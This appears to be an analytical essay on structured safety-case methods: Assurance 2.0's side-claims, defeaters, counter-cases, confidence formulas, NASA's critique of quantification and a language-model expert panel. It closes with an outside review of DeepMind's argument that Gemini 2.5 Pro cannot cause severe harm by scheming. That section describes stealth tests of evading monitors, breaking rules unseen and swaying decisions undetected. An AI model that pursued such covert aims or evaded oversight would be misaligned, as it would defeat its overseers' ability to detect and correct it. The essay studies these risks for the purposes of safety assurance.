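| The author marks it as an assumption | True | Whether the written justification is good enough |
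| A reviewer attaches a defeater to the assumption | Unsupported | Whether the defeater is right |
| The author accepts that defeater as a residual risk | True | Whether the risk is small enough |

Marking the side-claim as an assumption changes the label on the whole safety case from "unsupported" to "true", even though nothing new has been learned about the hazards. An author short of time could do the same in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) by redrawing a goal as an assumption oval.

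Assurance 2.0 requires more of assumptions than GSN does. Bloomfield and colleagues say that an author must justify an assumption as well as label it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that an assumption covering a gap in the reasoning needs an "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. For a modest premise, such as the number of hours a year that a machine will run, a paragraph of explanation may meet that standard. For the completeness of a hazard list, a convincing paragraph would have to describe who searched, how they searched and what they found. Writing it would take most of the work of supporting the claim with evidence, so if the standard is read strictly, authors save very little effort by assuming the premises that matter most.

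Enforcement is the weak point. The software checks the form of the argument, leaves people to judge the quality of justifications, and treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. The designers considered a box for reviewers to tick when they were satisfied, but preferred defeaters because a defeater records the reason for an objection. This is a sensible way to store objections, but it makes a justification nobody has read look the same as one that ten experts have approved. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports, and these rules would not have required it to sign off at all.

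### Defeaters

The term "defeater" comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished defeaters that contradict a claim from those that cast doubt on the step leading to it. Later writers on safety added a third kind, which casts doubt on the evidence. A near miss that matches nothing on a hazard list contradicts the claim that the list is complete. If the author had inferred completeness from the accident records of an older model, a reviewer could cast doubt on that step by pointing out that the new model works differently. Finding that half the records were missing would cast doubt on the evidence.

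An objection can start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody must investigate it and either dismiss it or turn it into a specific defeater, supported by its own argument. If the defeater proves wrong, the original argument stands. Otherwise, the author must change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless the problem is small enough to accept.

Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The claim that the light is OK rests on subclaims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. The side-claim is that these are the only things to consider. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-claim, objecting that each part might work today and fail soon. The electrician can answer this objection for the bulb, which is a long-lasting LED. Nobody has an answer for the switch or the wiring, so the defeater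 remains open and the software marks both the side-claim and the top claim as unsupported. The argument's author then has to say what "OK" means and argue separately about the present and the future.

In this example, everything the electrician had written about the three parts could be true. The fault was the unstated premise that a light that works now will keep working, and the side-claim gave the reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

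The rules also favour the critic more than GSN's do. In GSN, a reviewer's challenge to an assumption is unfinished until the reviewer supports it. In Assurance 2.0, a bare doubt is enough to stop the top claim from counting as true, and the author has to deal with it. This works well for a decisive premise, because the author usually has better access to the evidence, but a frivolous objection could also delay a good safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the author to mark a defeater as addressed, with an explanation, when a full refutation would be tedious, though an author could misuse this to close a serious objection.

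Defeaters work only on premises that somebody thinks to question. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the phrase "unknown knowns" from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek for things that people presuppose without realising it. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is an example. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for defeaters as systematically as engineers look for hazards, using lists of past failures and of common fallacies. They also think software could propose typical objections to each kind of block, because there are so few kinds. For a decomposition, the obvious objection is that its list is incomplete. In 2024 they were still developing these methods.

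### Eliminative argumentation and counter-cases

Some engineers build the whole argument out of defeaters. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed this approach, called eliminative argumentation, from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Engineers using it start from the claim that the system is unsafe, list the reasons it might be, and try to refute each one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite successful uses on real systems, including the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

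Goodenough and his colleagues also proposed expressing progress as a count of resolved defeaters. Diemert and colleagues explain that an author who has resolved seven out of nine defeaters writes 7|9. The method does not determine how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. An author could improve the count by inventing several trivial variations of one objection and answering them all. The count also leaves out any defeater that nobody has thought of.

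The deeper difficulty is that the argument again needs a premise about completeness. Suppose the author lists three ways in which a pump could be unsafe and refutes all three. The pump could still be unsafe in a fourth way. Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues give for Clarissa, when every listed reason for "the system is unsafe" is false, that claim is unsupported, since it might still be true for some other reason. "The system is safe" is then unsupported too. To finish the argument, the author must show that the list of reasons is complete, just as an ordinary safety case must show that the list of hazards is.

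Leveson objected that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence of safety. Eliminative argumentation partly addresses this objection by having the author start with a list of ways the system could be unsafe. However, the same author then has a strong incentive to refute the list.

A counter-case separates the two jobs further. It is a full argument for the opposite conclusion, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving it to a different team. The team writing the safety case must deal with every serious danger, while the opposing team needs only one good defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs only one way in.

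A counter-case is probably the most direct way to test the assumption that all hazards have been identified. The team writing it would have to look for a hazard that is not on the list. Finding one would disprove the assumption, and failing to find one would be some evidence for it, provided that the team had enough time and knowledge to succeed.

A team working in complete isolation may raise objections unrelated to the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest starting from the safety case, attacking each of its claims and reasserting each defeater marked as resolved. That makes the counter-case more relevant, but it could also lead the second team to overlook the same things as the first, because a hazard missing from the safety case gives them no claim to attack or defeater to reassert. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby described counter-cases as a novel area that still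 needed evaluation.

### Residual doubts and when to stop

Some doubts will remain after any investigation. An aircraft may be able to withstand two simultaneous faults, and records may show that this has always been enough, but three faults could still occur. The author can accept such a defeater as a residual doubt after assessing its risk, which combines how likely it is to matter with the worst harm it could do.

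Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four levels. The safety case's author must remove or reduce a significant risk. A minor risk is acceptable alone, but many together may not be. For example, ten might be tolerable but a hundred too many. A group of minor risks is manageable if their total stays below the threshold for concern. Negligible risks are too trivial to matter even when added together. Only negligible risks and manageable groups of minor ones may remain at the end.

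This assessment applies only to defeaters that the author has accepted, so it misses an assumption unless somebody first records a doubt about it. For example, an author who writes "there will be no more than two faults" as an assumption does not have to ask what a third fault would do. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that the concern can be recorded as either an assumption or an unresolved defeater, and prefer the defeater because it is "a more explicit recognition". If they made that preference a rule for every assumption on which the top claim depends, it would close much of the loophole.

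A missing hazard is harder to assess than a third fault. Engineers know roughly what happens when another sensor fails, and may have records of how often sensors fail. For a hazard that nobody has identified, they can only assume that the worst consequence could be as bad as anything the system can do. If the system can kill people, the risk would then be significant unless there were strong reasons to think such a hazard very unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that consequences can be hard to work out, and for now they rely on experts' best efforts.

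Work on the safety case may stop when it is indefeasible, meaning that its authors have dealt with every doubt they know of and are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. They may still have doubts, provided they have examined and consciously accepted them.

The test requires looking beyond the evidence in the document. It was entirely credible that Nimrod maintenance crews knew of more leaks than the safety case allowed for, so anyone applying the test seriously would have had to ask them.

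### Whether safety arguments can be deductive

People seldom argue deductively about the real world. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name "natural language deductivism" to criticize treating everyday arguments as if they were proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride". They reply that, unlike people in a debate, a safety case's authors can choose its structure and need only a few simple kinds of step. Any complicated reasoning, such as proving that a program meets its specification, happens outside the argument and enters it as evidence. They also accept that the premises are only "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion can be no more certain than that.

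A critic could object that this makes the demand too easy to meet. An author can turn any weak step into a deductive one by adding the side-claim "If these subclaims are true, the system is safe". The step is then valid, but the side-claim is as doubtful as the original step was.

Moving the doubt is still useful. For example, a deductive version of EUROCONTROL's argument about flight crew training needs the side-claim that a fully specified training programme is a valid one. Seeing that premise written out, a reader would naturally ask whether it is true, which the original diagram did not prompt them to do. The benefit depends on authors writing specific side-claims. If a side-claim merely restates the step, a reviewer should treat it as a sign that nobody has worked out why the step holds.

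Authors who apply the method to AI systems don't always reach a finished deductive argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expands part of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and describes the result as incomplete because defeaters remain.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for an AI system at a company called RobotCorp. The case is not expected to be logically valid at its current stage of development. An unfinished argument with visible gaps is more useful to a regulator than one that looks complete, but it can't yet justify using the system.

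### Whether anyone can show that all hazards are identified

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know this. They write in their 2022 report that an argument over hazards amounts to saying that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". They suggest that, in practice, evidence of diligent hazard analysis by a well-accepted method might be enough to support the side-claim.

That answer is weaker than their own rules for evidence. They distinguish what evidence measures from the useful conclusion an author wants to draw from it. Their example is from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in damaged aircraft that had returned and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The figures seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour, but the statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit in the engines were probably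 missing from the count because they had crashed, so the engines needed the armour.

A record of a hazard analysis likewise measures what a team did, but the useful conclusion is that the team's list of hazards is complete. To reach it, the author needs the further premise that this method, used by such a team, finds all the serious hazards of this kind of system. For a system unlike any before it, there may be almost no evidence for that premise.

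The method therefore can't make an unprovable premise provable, but it can require the author to replace "All hazards have been identified" with a more modest claim and say what supports it. For example, the author might claim that two independent teams found no further hazards and that the remaining risk is low enough for a six-month trial. Anyone deciding whether to allow the trial would learn more from these claims than from the original one.

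### Who decides what is credible

The test of "no credible new information" leaves room for bias. The people who thought the Nimrod was safe anyway might have dismissed an engineer's worry about overflowing fuel as not credible, and so concluded that the test was met.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim to remove judgement. They describe the assessment as straightforward, because people know what they have to decide, but not easy. To guard against bias, they would make people record their doubts and their reasons for dismissing them, so that others can disagree. They also want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement" explaining how they understood the system and why they accepted or rejected it. Having to write one would make it harder for an assessor to approve a report without reading it.

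However, assessors may not see these doubts, because Clarissa can hide defeaters and the arguments about them. This is partly to avoid clutter and partly because some people think assessors should judge the finished argument independently. One of the developers' colleagues compares an assurance argument to a legal brief, which presents one side. But if the record is hidden, assessors have to think of objections to an assumption themselves, when they could have read the ones already raised and judged the answers.

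Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that no rule for arguments can make up for people who don't want to find problems. Writing about the design faults behind the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they conclude that their methods "cannot operate effectively outside a genuine safety culture".

### The cost of the extra work

Every side-claim needs support, and that support may contain steps with side-claims of their own. This adds work, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that stricter rules save effort elsewhere, because authors have fewer choices to make and spend less time disputing what a diagram means. They also want authors to reuse arguments. Experts would write and check a general argument, called a theory, about a subject such as a type of software test. Someone writing a particular safety case would then have to show only that the theory suits the system and that the engineers applied it correctly.

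Bloomfield and Rushby explain the idea with an example by Michael Holloway, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument has four grounds: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important grounds and whether they are sufficient. A father can't easily judge that, so they would refer him to a separate theory of young men's driving, written by people who have studied the statistics.

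This should work well where many systems share the same problems. But it also moves a premise about completeness into a document that most users of the theory will not re-examine, so a mistake there could spread to every safety case that relies on it. It offers less help with new technology, for which nobody has yet written a reliable theory. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons for trusting a machine-learning system after it is built, because it lacks the kind of design that could provide such reasons.

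For less dangerous systems, they would let authors provide less or cheaper evidence. Authors could not delete a subclaim to save money, because the remaining subclaims would no longer guarantee the conclusion.

No one knows whether the savings outweigh the extra work. Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers, and later papers describe worked examples and software. None of this measures how long an Assurance 2.0 case takes to write, or whether its reviewers find more false premises than reviewers of an ordinary safety case. An experiment could give two groups the same system and the same list of hazards with one missing, ask one group to write side-claims, and compare how many people in each group notice the omission.

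## Putting numbers on assumptions, and NASA's test of the idea

In Assurance 2.0, an assumption counts as true once its author has justified it, whether the justification is overwhelming or barely adequate. Assessors can express partial confidence by giving the assumption a probability. An assumption treated as certain adds no doubt to the conclusion, but if assessors give it a 90% chance of being true, their confidence in every claim that depends on it falls. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this effect. In 2016, two NASA researchers examined twelve and found that nine could give implausible results. The method in a December 2025 report by Bloomfield and Rushby avoids some of those results, but people still have to supply the probabilities, and they can overrate a weak assumption.

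### How doubt about an assumption reaches the conclusion

Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as an assessor's estimate of the probability that it is true. In their method, assessors calculate confidence last, after checking the argument's logic and dealing with its defeaters. Assessors or other experts supply a probability for each assumption and for each step from evidence to a claim. The assessors then use these figures to calculate confidence in the top claim.

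For a claim that rests on evidence, the formula is:

conf(useful claim) = P(useful claim | measured claim) × conf(side-claim)

The vertical bar means "given". In the earlier example of a substitution step, the measured claim is that tests covered the code to the required level. The useful claim drawn from it is that the code has no unreachable parts, such as old debugging routines that a fault might reactivate. The side-claim is that engineers measured the coverage on the code the machine actually runs rather than on the version the programmers wrote.

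Suppose the tests justify 95% confidence if the engineers measured the right code.

| Confidence in the side-claim | Calculation | Confidence in the useful claim |
|---|---|---|
| Taken as certain | 0.95 × 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95 | about 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 × 0.5 | 0.475 |

The formula leaves out the chance that the software is fine even though the engineers measured the wrong code. In the last row, the true probability could be anywhere from 47.5%, if a false side-claim always means unreachable code, to 97.5%, if it never does. The 0.475 is therefore the confidence that the argument justifies, not a best estimate of the probability.

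For steps with several subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier papers offered two rules. The product rule multiplies the confidences:

conf(parent) ≥ conf(subclaim 1) × … × conf(subclaim n)

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and treats any total above 1 as 1:

doubt(parent) ≤ doubt(subclaim 1) + … + doubt(subclaim n)

Both rules treat a side-claim as one more term. The simple product assumes that the claims are independent, whereas the sum of doubts gives a lower limit on confidence that holds however the claims are related.

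In the two-hazard diagram, suppose assessors are 95% confident that engineers have mitigated each hazard. If they assume the hazard list is complete, both rules give about 90% for the top claim. If they are only 80% confident that it is complete, the product rule gives 72% and the sum of doubts gives at least 70%.

Both rules give longer arguments lower scores. With 100 claims at 99% each, the product rule gives 37% confidence and the sum of doubts gives zero. An author who writes down every premise therefore scores lower than one who leaves some out, which is a bad incentive in a method meant to expose doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use.

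### Different rules for different steps

In the 2025 report, the calculation depends on how the subclaims support the parent claim. When a step divides up the hazards, assessors average their confidence in the parts, weighting each by its share of the risk. In the report's example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30%, and other cases, such as both hazards occurring together, for 10%. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. Confidence of 99% in the side-claim that the division is complete reduces this to 89.6%.

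An average is an odd measure here, because if the parent claim means that all three parts are under control, it can't be more probable than the least certain part, at 80%. The 90.5% makes more sense as the share of the risk that the evidence addresses.

When two different kinds of evidence support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts. If testing leaves 5% doubt and automated analysis of the code leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5%, provided the two methods fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that assessors are 90% confident in the side-claim that the methods are different enough, which brings confidence in the parent claim to about 89.5%.

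That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so adding evidence has lowered the result. The formula assumes that the step fails if a side-claim is false. This is reasonable for the claim that a hazard list is complete, but not for the claim that two methods are independent. Even if the analysis had all the same blind spots as the tests, the tests would still justify 95%. A number for an assumption is useful only if the formula also reflects what would happen if the assumption were false.

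### What NASA's researchers tried

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which link uncertain statements in a diagram and specify how the probability of each depends on the others. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, which keeps disbelief in a claim separate from uncertainty about it. The remaining one used weighted averages.

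The usual evidence for a technique was a single worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed some details and checked whether the answer was still plausible. They kept the original weights and formulas so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. They could not test the other three this way because the papers contained no suitable example to vary.

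One counterexample applies a Dempster-Shafer technique to an argument that engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. The evidence for each of the first 20 is formal verification, a mathematical check, which scores 0.8 for sufficiency, 0.1 for insufficiency and 0.1 for uncertainty. The top claim scores 0.801 for sufficiency. Graydon and Holloway then reversed the evidence for the twentieth hazard, giving it 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.9 for insufficiency. The top claim's score fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the technique. A regulator who looked only at that score would have little reason to ask about a hazard that engineers had probably failed to eliminate.

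They then counted the first 19 hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. How engineers divide hazards is partly arbitrary, so it should not have determined whether the argument was acceptable.

Another counterexample tests the assumption that a hazard list is complete. A Bayesian network technique calculates confidence that a system is safe, based on the premise that engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. In the original example, assessors are 85% confident that hazard identification was complete, and the resulting confidence in safety is 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose to 90.0%, and when they lowered it to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. By this calculation, someone almost certain that the list was missing hazards would still be fairly confident that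 the system was safe.

A third technique uses a questionnaire to assess how far to trust a hazard log. Its questions include whether someone independent checked the log and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log compiled by one engineer and checked by another, both with a long history of incompetence. The log could still score very highly, because a record of incompetence counts as information on competence.

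Only two of the techniques had any evidence from users. In an experiment with 31 master's students, one technique's answers typically differed from the students' by about one step on a five-point scale, and the students differed from their own earlier answers by almost as much. In a survey about the other technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they judged it from a presentation.

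Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify relying on these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. Their counterexamples show that a technique can fail but not how often it does. They accept that an imperfect technique might still be accurate in most cases, but say its proposers must show that it is. They add that no one has a trustworthy source for the probabilities, and that few of the papers explain how much confidence would be enough.

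### How well the 2025 reply works

Bloomfield and Rushby convincingly answer the counterexample about the hazard list. In their method, the list's completeness is a side-claim, so they multiply the result by the confidence that the list is complete. The table uses 90% confidence in the combined subclaims, a figure they take from the original example.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Bayesian network technique | Multiplying by the side-claim |
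|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

They add that assessors would never reach the calculation in the last row, because they would already have rejected the side-claim as untrue. (Their report gives the lowest value as 0.01%, but NASA used 0.1%.)

They give the same answer to the example with 21 hazards. The twentieth subclaim would fail the logical check, and assessors would have to fix the argument before calculating anything. This works for a claim with almost no support, but a doubtful claim might pass the check. Suppose assessors accept 20 subclaims at 95% and one at 70%, all with equal weight. The average is 93.8%, barely below 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their new rules are not very sensitive to one subclaim among many. The protection therefore comes from people rejecting weak claims, not from the total. Anyone who read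 the individual figures would still see the 70%, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect such figures to prompt further investigation.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about dividing up hazards is weaker. With two subclaims at 95% and 50%, a simple average is 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because hazards usually divide naturally. A better answer is to use the weights in their own formula. If the weights reflect risk, the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the original one and the average stays at 72.5%. But somebody must then estimate how much risk each hazard carries, and a hazard missing from the list gets no weight.

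The reply also does not show that people can estimate the probabilities accurately. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated how likely a system was to fail, discussed their answers and revised them. Three still gave very high failure rates, and the average estimates of the other nine seem to have differed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000.

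### Separating evidence from prior belief

An assessor may give a claim a high probability because of strong evidence, or because the assessor believed it all along. Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures to tell the two apart. For a claim C and evidence E, two of these measures are:

Keynes = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The first measures how much the evidence raised the probability of the claim. The second compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. A score of zero means the evidence made no difference.

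In an example with invented probabilities, correct software passes its tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.07% of the time. The ratio is about 3, so Good's measure, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is about 0.47. An assessor who was 98.5% sure the software was correct before the tests would be 99.5% sure afterwards, while one who started at 50% would reach only 75%. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" were like the first assessor, and weak evidence would have left them almost certain.

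A bare assumption scores zero on Keynes's measure because no evidence has changed its probability. The measure could therefore distinguish an assumption that someone rates at 95% from a claim that tests have raised to 95%. But Bloomfield and Rushby use these measures only to decide whether evidence is good enough to accept. After that, they use only the probability in the calculation, so the assumption and the tested claim count equally.

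### Language models as the experts

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues applied the older rules to an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Because nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that hasn't been invented yet, the argument also includes the claim that the company would detect any such attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the company revises its safety case within the next five, and it shuts the system down within one more.

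Barrett and colleagues used hypothetical probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three subclaims. They gave four side-claims probabilities between 70% and 90%, the lowest being for the claim that a test of the shutdown procedure represented real conditions. The product rule gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, and adding up the doubts gives zero. If all four side-claims were certain, the product would be 43%, so doubts about the side-claims remove more than half of the confidence. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%.

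Bloomfield and Rushby later defended the product rule for this example, because each stage depends on the one before. Multiplying gives the chance that every stage meets its own deadline. But the company could also finish in seven days if detection took two days and the revision took four, so the result is probably lower than the actual chance of finishing in seven days.

To get less arbitrary probabilities, Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They had no access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the estimates were close enough. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed less.

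They first tested this panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's users. They then asked it about eight defeaters in the cyber argument. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 69% for "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed". It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around its fine-tuning. Ten repeated runs gave similar figures.

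Similar answers are not necessarily right. Graydon and Holloway had already observed that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be repeatable. Fifty instances of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. We also learn little about the defeaters from the forecasting test. A Metaculus question has a deadline and a definite outcome, but nobody can look up whether 69% was a good estimate for a statement that attacks "may" stay undisclosed. A better forecasting model would not solve that problem without more precise questions.

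Barrett and colleagues concluded that the figures are useful for comparing options, but not reliable as a measure of confidence in the whole argument. In their example, refuting the doubt about slow detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about the shutdown would raise it to 20%. A team could use such a comparison to decide what to investigate first, although this one also depends on invented figures. They also thought that making estimates could improve a safety case, and recommended that people outside the company search for defeaters.

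### What a number can reveal about an assumption

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which putting a number on an assumption leads to a better argument. The claim that some software is correct assumes that the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right, is correct. Assessors put their confidence in this assumption at 92%, compared with 97% and 99% for the other two claims in the calculation. Because the assumption is the weakest of the three, the argument's author replaces it with a claim supported by reviews of the oracle and by how easy the specification is to test, which raises confidence in the oracle to 98%. In a Bayesian network for the same example, the chance of incorrect software passing falls from 33% to 13% when a testable specification is required.

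The figure drew attention to the oracle only because somebody already doubted it. If the assessors had written 99%, the assumption would have looked as sound as everything else. The number only recorded their opinion, but that can still be useful. An assumption oval doesn't show whether its author is 70% or 99% sure, and if two assessors write down those two figures, they can discuss why they differ.

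Assessors can learn more by setting an assumption's probability to 50% and recalculating, which shows how much the conclusion depends on it even if they don't know its real probability. The product rule is little help here, because halving any premise's probability halves the result, whether the premise is decisive or minor. A carefully built Bayesian network can distinguish decisive premises from minor ones, but someone has to work out how the premises are related.

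In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object that a reader cannot tell from a number how somebody chose it. They would label each claim true, false or uncertain. If a side-claim is uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain too, however good the rest of the argument is. They would let an author assume a claim only if someone can enforce it, someone can detect when it fails and respond, or it is reasonable to make another party responsible for it.

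The completeness of a hazard list would probably meet none of these conditions. Without strong evidence that the list is complete, the top claim would be uncertain, and the author could not change that by writing "95%". This treatment is stricter than any of the formulas, which suits a premise that could overturn the whole conclusion. Assessors could still mistake weak evidence for strong, and Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real safety case.

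Numerical methods may at least be quick enough to use. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that applying one of three such methods to an argument with about 350 elements would take 13 to 26 hours. Diemert and Weber chose the timings behind this estimate by intuition, allowing an average of five minutes for each judgement about an item of evidence. In five minutes, an assessor could write down a probability that a hazard list is complete, but searching for a missing hazard would take much longer.

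## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the case using Assurance 2.0 and published their findings in April 2026. They looked closely at the premise that people under ordinary oversight at work cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram listed evidence for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning behind it.

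### How the argument works

In 2024, researchers sketched three ways to argue that an AI system would not cause a catastrophe by scheming. A developer could argue that the system is incapable of scheming, that it is incapable of doing harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. For each argument, the researchers described how tests could supply evidence and which assumptions would have to hold.

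DeepMind chose an inability argument, which rests on the model lacking capabilities it would need to do harm. DeepMind therefore doesn't have to show that the model has no unintended aims, which would be harder because a scheming model would hide them. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument. It covers stealth, which is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting the model is running in.

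The argument has this form:

severe harm implies (top human-level stealth AND basic situational awareness)

NOT top human-level stealth OR NOT basic situational awareness

therefore NOT severe harm

The reasoning is valid, because the conclusion must be true if both premises are true. DeepMind defended the upper premise by citing what it called expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, and by comparing AI models with human employees to argue that severe harm also requires stealth. The lower premise rests on tests of the model. Because of the "OR", DeepMind needed to show only that the model lacks one of the two capabilities.

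The comparison with employees makes the argument depend on both what the model can do and how well people watch it. If nobody were watching, a model would need no stealth. The reviewers noticed this on first reading and wondered whether DeepMind was really making an argument about safeguards.

### The tests

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In a stealth test called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works as a customer support agent and must handle as many requests as it can. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to understand how the checks work. In a situational awareness test called Max Tokens, the task requires more text than a setting allows the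 model to produce at once. The model can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

Phuong and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested had a concerning level of either capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests that most directly measured covering up an action and evading a monitor. The results were less reassuring in a test of influence over people's decisions, where models swayed the decision undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

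In November 2025 Google reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google judged the model's performance broadly similar to that of the Gemini 2.5 models.

### The outside review

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett had already helped calculate confidence in an argument about AI and cyberattacks, and Robin Bloomfield is one of the two creators of Assurance 2.0. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of about four person-months. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

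The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong clarified the intended top claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They did not see any internal hazard records or descriptions of oversight that DeepMind may have. When they report something missing, they mean it is missing from what DeepMind published.

Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it. Two of them later went through the argument claim by claim, taking one branch each, and then criticised each other's work. They also listed ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm, to compare with DeepMind's list.

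The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses compared with most public justifications for releasing AI models. They commended DeepMind for making the tests public.

### The premise about human oversight

DeepMind's diagram contains the claim "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The phrase "top human-level" in the argument comes from this claim. If ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, similar oversight should also stop a model, unless the model is as good at concealment as the most skilled humans.

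The premise therefore determines how low Gemini must score on the stealth tests to count as safe. Suppose the most skilled humans score 90 for stealth on an invented scale and Gemini scores 70. Gemini is safe if severe harm requires a score of 90, but the same result shows that it is dangerous if oversight is weaker than DeepMind thought and 60 is enough.

DeepMind described its evidence for the premise as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data that supported the premise. The closest thing they found was a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. They called this an "intuitive analogy".

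DeepMind did describe three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or people's decisions, and the reviewers considered these a useful starting point. But these threats come from AI models, so they don't show that oversight has stopped humans. Also, according to the diagram, humans "cannot" cause severe harm, but according to the paragraph, the most skilled people might.

A reader could easily miss the problem because the premise has a box of evidence beneath it, so it doesn't look like an assumption and would pass a check for unsupported claims. The Nimrod safety case similarly cited service data for a leak rate that the data contradicted. Assurance 2.0 requires an explicit step explaining what the evidence contains and why it supports the claim. Someone writing that step for DeepMind would have had to name the examples, and would probably have noticed that there were none.

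### Three more premises behind it

The reviewers worked out what else would have to be true for the comparison with employees to hold.

| What DeepMind needs to be true | Why the reviewers doubt it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight has historically been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders | It has failed in several well-known cases |
| Companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees | DeepMind itself notes that people may trust AI more, and that companies have an economic reason to watch it less |
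| AI systems are similar enough to humans in the ways that matter for oversight | DeepMind itself notes that AI can work much faster, has more opportunities to do harm and may have superhuman skills in some areas |

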